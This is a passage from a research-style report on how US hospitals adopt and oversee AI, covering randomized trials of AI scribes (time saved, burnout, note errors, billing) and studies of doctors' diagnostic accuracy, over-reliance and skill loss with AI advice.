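Surveys of costs and returns have a similar problem. In the Eliciting Insights survey, more than half of the systems that measured their return on AI reported getting back at least twice what they spent. That figure leaves out systems that couldn't measure their return, and Condon (2026), in *CFOs struggle to prove AI’s value*, reports that many can't yet attribute financial results to AI. In AKASA's survey, cost was the biggest obstacle even for larger systems. A small hospital may also be unable to wait for the savings.

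Training often lags behind installation. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 75% of clinicians lack guidance on Epic's AI tools.

### Who checks the tools

Most of the national evidence on oversight concerns predictive AI. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using it in 2024 had checked at least some of their models for accuracy (71% had checked most or all), 74% had checked at least some for bias (57% most or all) and 79% had monitored at least some after installing them (58% most or all).

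Three-quarters of these hospitals had more than one group responsible for evaluating the models. The most common was a committee or task force for predictive AI, at 66%. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each might assume that another has done the checking.

A hospital that tests its predictive models has some of the staff and habits it needs to oversee generative AI. Yet among hospitals that used predictive models but did none of the three checks for most of them, Everson and colleagues found that 28% had already adopted generative AI. Checking an AI scribe also differs from checking a risk score, because the scribe's note has to be compared with a conversation rather than with what happened to the patient.

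More recent evidence suggests oversight still trails adoption. Based on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports significant gaps in strategy, validation, testing environments and the measurement of success. Doximity's surveys of doctors also found that clear workplace rules were rare.

The Joint Commission, the main organization that accredits US hospitals, has tried to set a common standard. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance asks hospitals to:

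- set up policies and a governance structure for AI;
- protect patients' privacy and be open with them about its use;
- secure the data that AI tools use;
- monitor the quality of tools after installation;
- report safety problems confidentially;
- assess risks and bias;
- train staff.

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. The Joint Commission also announced plans for a voluntary certification based on it. Certification could show that a hospital has sensible procedures, but not that its AI scribe writes accurate notes. Hospitals that already have a committee and staff to do the work are presumably the most likely to seek it. A small independent hospital may need more help than a checklist can give.

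### Did doctors' use push hospitals to buy AI?

HealthLeaders' *Physician AI Adoption Surges, Forcing Health System Leaders to Shift From Experimentation to Governance* (2026) treats the AMA's 81% as a turning point for health systems. Hospitals can't have installed the tools described above in response to that number, because the AMA didn't publish it until March 2026. The finance association did its survey in April 2025, and the hospital association finished its own in October 2025.

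Hospitals' use of generative AI and doctors' use of AI both grew quickly over roughly the same period. Either could have contributed to the other, and better language models probably contributed to both. Doctors could have driven hospitals' purchases before anyone measured doctors' use of AI, so the dates don't settle whether they did.

The type of tool says more about whether hospitals or doctors led its adoption. Chart summaries and drafted replies run inside the EHR, so their growth must depend on hospitals' decisions. At McLeod, doctors helped choose the scribe, but the system's leaders started the search, and most doctors could use the product only after McLeod bought it. Doctors can adopt research chatbots before their hospitals do. A hospital might discover that half its doctors already use one on their phones and buy a version with better privacy protection.

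The differences between hospitals also suggest that supply matters. Having Epic is the strongest predictor of generative AI adoption in Richwine and colleagues' analysis, and doctors rarely choose their hospital's EHR. Money also matters. But Yang and Graetz found that 73% of Epic hospitals with the heaviest workloads per employee had AI scribes, compared with 62% of those with the lightest, after adjusting for other traits. The busier hospitals may have been responding to overworked doctors, even if few of those doctors had used AI before.

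Some chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at major health systems complain that investment in AI is outpacing strategic discipline (Dyrda, 2026, *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold on the strategy*). Their complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that hospitals are reluctantly catching up with their doctors.

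## Trials and comparison studies of AI scribes

AI scribes save many doctors time on notes, but usually only minutes a day. In the most reliable studies, the average saving ranged from nothing measurable to about 22 minutes a day. Burnout scores improved in both randomized trials that compared a scribe with usual care, even among doctors whose scribe saved them no measurable time.

### From conversation to signed note

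An AI scribe produces a note in four steps, and a mistake at one step can carry over into the next. Suppose a patient says that she takes 15 milligrams of a drug and that her sister has heart trouble.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A phone or microphone picks up the conversation | It misses a quiet remark, or a finding the doctor never speaks aloud |
| Transcription | Speech recognition turns the sound into words and labels the speakers | "15" becomes "50" |
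| Drafting | A language model selects what matters and arranges it as a note | The sister's heart trouble disappears, or becomes the patient's own |
| Review | The doctor corrects the draft and signs it | The doctor skims the draft and misses the mistake |

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes the middle two steps in Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself. The software first identifies the speaker and language of each word. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turns the transcript into a note, even if the speakers switch between languages. Note Buddy can process about 96,000 words at once, or more than ten hours of ordinary conversation, so a long visit should fit within its limit.

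According to *Beyond human ears*, some AI scribes process the conversation as it happens and others work from a recording afterwards. Some put the draft straight into the EHR, while others require the doctor to copy it over, which adds another chance for a mistake.

As with chart summaries, the doctor is more likely to catch a wrong statement, such as "50 milligrams", than a missing one, such as the sister's heart trouble. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* calls for more research on how omissions and false additions affect patients' health and on how well scribes understand different accents.

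A scribe can also change after a hospital has tested it. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) point out that the vendor can update the software without notice, so the scribe in week 15 may not work like the one in week 2. Their team at the University of Wisconsin looks for sudden shifts in usage and documentation data over rolling two-week periods.

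### The randomized trials

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%. Trials in working clinics have found much smaller reductions.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe called Nabla, or carry on as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024, and its main outcome was the time physicians spent writing each note.

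Nabla reduced that time by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval, 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by an estimated 1.7%, but the interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so the trial doesn't show that DAX saved any time.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors using the Nabla scribe spent an average of 4 minutes 30 seconds on each note before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a saving of 41 seconds. Doctors in the control group, who had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds, which leaves about 23 seconds per note attributable to Nabla. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day, that is less than eight minutes.

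Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, so the average saving of 23 seconds includes many visits without it. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, it was about 78 seconds per visit (23 ÷ 0.295). *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar saving of 73 seconds when it compared emergency visits with and without a scribe. But doctors probably use a scribe when they expect it to help, so using it for every patient might save less than 78 seconds per visit.

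The Wisconsin trial was smaller but ran longer. Afshar and Baumann's team enrolled 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners or physician assistants. All of them got a scribe made by Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start using it in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial. The researchers could compare people who had the scribe with people still waiting for it, and each person's results before and after getting it.

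Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe cut time on notes by about 22 minutes a day (interval 10 to 33 minutes). Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result depended on a few extreme values. When the researchers removed the highest 3%, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The reduction in time on notes held up in a similar check.

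UW Health's press release *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* puts the saving in documentation time at 30 minutes a day. That figure matches the fragile after-hours result, not the 22 minutes for notes. The release also quotes the health system's chief medical information officer as saying that a trial like this "provides indisputable data".

A third trial, at Duke, had 160 volunteers try two scribes in random order (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*). One saved about three minutes more per day on notes than the other, and the volunteers preferred it. Evening work barely changed with either. Because no group went without a scribe, the trial is good evidence on which of the two to buy but weaker evidence on whether to buy one.

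### Users and non-users at five academic centers

In the largest careful comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. They counted the 1,809 who received access to a scribe as adopters, whether or not they used it. The study wasn't randomized, and at four of the five systems, eligible clinicians chose whether to have a scribe.

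The researchers compared the change in documentation time among users with the change among non-users, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because users spent more time on notes to begin with. The averages below are hours of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2.68 | 2.57 | −0.11 |
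| Non-adopters | 2.55 | 2.66 | +0.11 |

The two changes differ by 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. After adjusting for the number of visits, the month and lasting differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated a saving of 16 minutes (interval 13.7 to 18.3), or 10% of adopters' documentation time.

Some groups saved more time than others. The first three rows give minutes per eight scheduled hours, and an asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

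| Change compared with non-adopters | All adopters | Primary care | Surgical specialties | Used the scribe in at least half of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | −16.0 | −26.9 | −7.0 | −27.3 |
| All time in the EHR | −13.4 | −25.0 | −2.8* | −21.3 |
| EHR time outside scheduled hours | −3.1* | −3.4* | −5.1* | −5.5* |
| Visits per week | +0.49 | +0.18* | +0.37* | +1.02 |

Total time in the EHR fell by less than documentation time did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the saved time to check notes, answer messages or deal with test results. This may also be why clinicians didn't clearly do less work after hours.

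Average weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. The adopters' increase of half a visit per week mostly reflects a smaller decline than in the other group.

At the rates in the table, a primary care doctor with 32 scheduled hours a week would save about 1 hour 50 minutes of documentation time each week, while a surgeon with the same hours would save less than half an hour. TechTarget quotes Rotenstein calling the savings in primary care "actually a big deal".

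The method controls for lasting differences between clinicians, such as typing speed. It can't rule out that some doctors asked for a scribe just as they were making other changes to save time. Mass General Brigham supplied about three-quarters of the non-adopters, though leaving it out didn't weaken the results. The health system had invested in Abridge, one of the vendors, during the study. The study appeared in the AMA's journal *JAMA*, and a past AMA president co-wrote it.

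Other studies report larger savings. The US Government Accountability Office's summary of the benefits cites one in which documentation time fell by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. Rotenstein and colleagues, who studied more clinicians and used a comparison group, found a percentage reduction half as large.

### What 15,791 hours means for one doctor

The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, estimated that AI scribes saved 15,791 hours of documentation between October 2023 and December 2024. Feldheim (2025) reports in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* that 7,260 physicians used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits over 63 weeks.

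| 15,791 hours divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 2,576,627 visits | 22 seconds per visit |
| 7,260 physicians | 2.2 hours each in 63 weeks |
| 7,260 physicians and 63 weeks | About 2 minutes a week each |

The total sounds large because the group multiplied a small saving per visit by more than 2.5 million visits. Even one second saved per visit would have added up to 716 hours.

Time savings varied widely around the average of two minutes a week, since many doctors hardly used the scribe or started late. The top third of users accounted for 89% of its use. According to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*, heavy users also saved two and a half times as much time per note as the rest. But even if the top third had saved all 15,791 hours, each doctor in that group would have saved only about six and a half hours over 63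 weeks, or six minutes a week.

Feldheim and Permanente Medicine both convert the 15,791 hours to 1,794 working days. At eight hours a day, the total is 1,974, so the published figure seems to have two digits swapped.

The group's ten-week pilot also found a small effect. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among 3,442 scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. Users' time therefore fell by about 12 seconds more, although rounding makes that figure imprecise. The AMA nevertheless titled its article on the pilot *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. A doctor with 20 visits a day would have to save three minutes per visit to save an hour, so faster note-writing can't account for most of it.

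### Why volunteers may gain more

Nearly all of these results come from people who wanted a scribe. The Wisconsin trial required "willingness to engage" with the technology. At UCLA, the researchers found candidates through leaders' referrals and department-wide emails, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper. Randomization makes the groups within a trial similar to each other, but the volunteers may still differ from doctors who didn't volunteer.

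Doctors who spend their evenings finishing notes have good reason to volunteer to use an AI scribe, and a lot of time to save. Those who finish each note in a minute with a template have little to gain, and editing an AI draft could slow them down. At Permanente, the doctors most likely to adopt the scribe had been spending more time on notes per appointment. Some who rarely or never used it thought editing took longer than typing from scratch.

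Among the volunteers in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one clinician reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

A hospital that required every doctor to use a scribe might therefore see a smaller average saving than these studies found. But some overworked doctors who never volunteered could benefit a lot with proper training. The volunteers also often left the scribe off, and only about a third of the adopters at the five academic centers are known to have used it in at least half their visits. Scribes may also have improved since the UCLA and Wisconsin trials ended in early 2025. A trial that randomly assigned whole clinics, including their reluctant doctors, would give hospitals a better idea of what to expect.

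### Burnout improves more than the clock suggests

Most doctors in the AMA's survey thought AI could ease burnout by taking over paperwork. The UCLA trial supports the hope that AI scribes can ease burnout, but not necessarily the idea that they do so by taking over paperwork. The table shows each scribe's effect compared with the control group, with 95% intervals.

| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
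|---|---|---|
| Burnout and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

DAX saved no measurable time, yet its users' scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla's users. A scribe may make a visit less tiring because the doctor no longer has to listen, remember and type at once, even if correcting the draft takes as long as writing the note. But everyone also knew who had a scribe, so doctors who got the tool they wanted may have rated their work more favorably, while those in the control group may have been disappointed. The trial can't separate these explanations, and the paper recommends larger trials to confirm the burnout results.

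In Wisconsin, the combined score for work exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Afshar and Baumann report that the share of participants with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfillment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.28). That increase would normally count as significant because the interval excludes zero, but it missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing two main outcomes.

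Studies without a control group are less convincing. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed volunteers at six health systems before and after 30 days with Abridge's scribe. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, according to the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*. That is a large drop for one month, and some of it could be due to the appeal of a new tool. For burnout surveys at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare, TIME notes that the researchers themselves said mainly enthusiasts may have replied.

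*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that pooled such studies, rated the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited. Its prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range of effects to expect in new settings, included the possibility of no effect. A hospital that buys a scribe can reasonably hope for less burnout among the doctors who want one, but can't be sure of it.

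### Errors in the notes

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. These ratings reflect only the mistakes that doctors noticed. The most common problems were missing information and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event.

The Wisconsin team used a language model to score 7,966 notes on several aspects of quality. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.97 for bringing information together. A language model can score thousands of notes, but it may miss some of the same things the scribe does. Permanente's early check covered only 35 AI-generated transcripts, which averaged 48 out of 50, Kaiser Permanente reports.

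In an Australian trial, clinicians accepted 58% of the drafts without changes (*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*). These drafts weren't necessarily correct, and the trial found some invented or incorrect content. Brady (2026) warns in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that hard-to-detect mistakes could lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

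Notes may also get longer. *For the record* describes several studies in which they did, even though doctors spent less time on them. A longer note may be more complete, but the next doctor has more to read, and a study of the first doctor's time savings won't count any time the second doctor loses.

### Whether patients agree to the recording

Few patients refuse to be recorded. In its pilot, Permanente put up posters, offered a one-page handout and obtained consent before each recording. Fewer than 10% of patients declined at UCLA, and 22 (0.08%) declined in Wisconsin, though the two trials may have counted refusals differently. A doctor who senses that a patient is uneasy can also leave the scribe off without asking, and that wouldn't count as a refusal.

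Not all patients who agree to the use of a scribe are comfortable with it. Of 118 patients who answered Permanente's survey, two-thirds were comfortable with the scribe, 26% were neutral and 8% felt some discomfort. The Wisconsin researchers also interviewed patients, who found their clinicians more attentive and the visit notes easier to read. But only 20 of the 856 people invited took part, and patients who disliked the recording may have been less willing to discuss it on a video call.

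### Higher bills

An AI scribe can raise a clinic's income in three ways, according to a medical informatics executive quoted by the Advisory Board (2026). First, its fuller notes may support billing a visit at Level 4 or 5, when a tired doctor might have written the bare minimum and billed for Level 3. Insurers pay more for the higher levels, which are for more complex visits. Second, the scribe can suggest billing codes that the doctor would have left out. Third, the time it saves may allow more visits.

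Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. Rotenstein and colleagues put it at $167 per clinician per month, with an interval from $87 to $248. The Advisory Board cites a University of California, San Francisco, study that found about $3,000 a year, or $250 a month. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute figure of $1,004 per provider per month for one health system. McLeod Health projected $2,629.

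The $167 figure is deliberately conservative. Rotenstein and colleagues used Medicare's prices, counted only payments for ordinary visits, and included adopters who hardly used their scribe. But they left out what the scribes cost, so the figure can't show whether a scribe pays for itself.

Insurers and hospitals disagree about whether the higher bills are justified. A Blue Cross Blue Shield study found that AI-assisted coding raised costs by $942 million through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). That figure covers AI-assisted hospital coding in general, so it doesn't show how much scribes raised costs. Companies that sell billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association calls the claims about AI and higher-level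 coding unsubstantiated and points to an aging population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that visits at six health systems with AI scribes shifted toward higher-paying codes between 2018 and 2024. Scribes weren't common for most of that period, and the rules for choosing a visit's billing level changed in 2021, so scribes can't have caused the whole shift. One of Trilliant's researchers told TechTarget that doctors had probably been under-coding their visits (*How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*).

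The Wisconsin trial offers some support for the hospitals' side. Professional coders checked 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, to see how well the notes supported the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, and the others scored 5.94. But the trial tested diagnosis codes, and much of the argument is about visit levels. Independent coders could settle that part of the argument by listening to recordings of visits and choosing a level without knowing what the clinic had billed.

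In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, a Johns Hopkins professor expects insurance premiums to rise to cover the higher charges. Patients who are uninsured or have a high deductible may pay more out of pocket.

A hospital that pays for human scribes can also save money by replacing them with AI scribes, even if it doesn't bill more. Afshar and Baumann report that their health system cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced spending on those scribes by $4.4 million.

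## Studies of AI advice and skill loss

In most recent trials, doctors diagnosed written cases better with a language model's help than without it, though usually not as well as the model did alone. The evidence that AI erodes skill is much weaker. One study of experienced doctors in Poland suggests that it does, but a later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In the AMA's survey, 74% of doctors expected AI to help with diagnosis, while 70% worried about trainees' skills and 28% about their own.

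### What AI can diagnose alone

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the cases of real emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* that the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians.

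Those physicians were two internal medicine attendings (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). Two other attendings judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from AI. That makes the judging fair, but a comparison with two doctors can't represent the whole profession. The model also worked from information hospital staff had already collected, so it didn't have to decide what to ask or notice that a patient looked gray. Peter Brodeur, one of the researchers, warned that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient (eWeek, *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*).

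*Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of 154 emergency patients in China, had a similar result. Three of the five models were right in 86% to 90% of cases, while junior emergency doctors were right in 77.5%. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

### Written cases with and without AI

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors diagnose difficult kidney cases with AI's help. It randomly assigned 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France, to work on up to ten cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5, a model that is now 16 months old. Participants included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

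Participants in the AI group answered each case alone before they saw GPT-5's suggestion. Their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right 178 times, but they switched to the right diagnosis in only 85 of those. Their first answers were also less accurate than the control group's (25.4% correct versus 37.2%). The difference could be due to chance, or they may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming.

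Bentegeac and colleagues summarize two earlier trials that found the same ranking. The cases and scoring methods differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (2026) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

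In the first two trials, the doctors without AI could consult conventional resources. In the kidney trial, the doctors without AI had nothing comparable, which may explain part of the larger gain. A doctor who uses a chatbot instead of a good reference work should expect a gain of less than 20 points.

Training may help doctors use AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Doctors with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one, according to Bentegeac and colleagues.

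In the October review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis. But that conclusion rests only on the 2024 trial, which used GPT-4, and the later trials contradict it.

Doctors' experience may affect whether they benefit from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the AI's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. The kidney trial found no clear difference by experience, though it was too small to rule one out.

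### Patients instead of written cases

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a language model in ordinary care, which is messier than a written case that contains the relevant facts and has one right answer. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to use the electronic health record with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers aren't physicians, but they have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own.

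The tool ran on a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, now 19 months old. It read what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The officer could follow or ignore its advice.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, which favors AI, but the interval from 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

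The officers' decisions did seem to improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better decisions may have had little effect on the two-week results because most patients had fevers or infections, and many would have recovered anyway.

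One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases matter greatly to families but are too rare to change average results much. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

The evidence from real care is stronger for software that marks images. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, though the trial didn't measure deaths. These results don't carry over to chatbots, though the AMA's "assistive diagnosis" covers both chatbots and image-marking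 software.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

A doctor can rely too much on a tool without losing any skills, for example by accepting a suggestion she would have rejected if she had worked through the case herself. Skill loss means she can no longer do unaided what she once could.

The clearest test of over-reliance is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In summer 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating AI output. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

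Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

That is a large loss, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. Advice that is wrong half the time is also much worse than a good model's.

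In the kidney trial, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. But those 69 appear to be all the correct first answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the share of doctors misled when the AI was wrong could be higher.

References can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from April 2025. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

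The physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the sources, so physicians who were already leaning toward the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result is a warning for users of reference chatbots, because some of these physicians switched to a wrong answer even after looking at its sources.

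Doctors also ignore good advice from AI. In the dermatology study, when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer in 61 of 171 cases. In Kenya, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those visits and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Telling doctors to be more skeptical of AI would reduce how often they follow bad advice, but they would probably also reject more good advice.

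### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The main evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

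Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers from September 2021 to March 2022. The 19 doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Lenharo explains that after the centers introduced AI, the doctors had it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

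The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, but exposure to AI still predicted a lower rate after the researchers accounted for age and sex.

The study used a before-and-after design with no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Clinics might also have sent different kinds of patients to the rooms with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

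The study's detection rate with the AI switched on is another reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, according to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*. Before the centers had AI, it was 28.4%. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If AI helped at all in Poland, the rate should have risen with it, unless the patients or working conditions had changed or the doctors were paying less attention even with the AI on. The 25.3% figure doesn't support the interpretation, in one reaction published by the Science Media Centre in Britain, that AI still spots more cancers overall.

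Yuichi Mori and his co-authors wrote only that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection. Lenharo goes further, writing that the study shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities. Mori told her that more studies were needed.

Mori also co-wrote the best follow-up so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen et al., 2026), which tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

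| | Before AI | With AI | After losing access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither the less experienced nor the experienced doctors had a detection rate clearly different from their starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths.

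Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. If so, the Polish doctors had developed a habit of looking less carefully but could still recognize an adenoma, though patients examined while the software was down would be just as badly off either way.

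### Trainees

In The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at Beth Israel Deaconess, calls a trainee's failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". Never-skilling is harder to study than skill loss because a trainee has no earlier performance to measure a decline from, so researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI.

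The Norwegian trial had no such group. Its less experienced doctors had already done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and their last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first. One might expect them to improve with practice over that time, so a flat result could mean that AI prevented some learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

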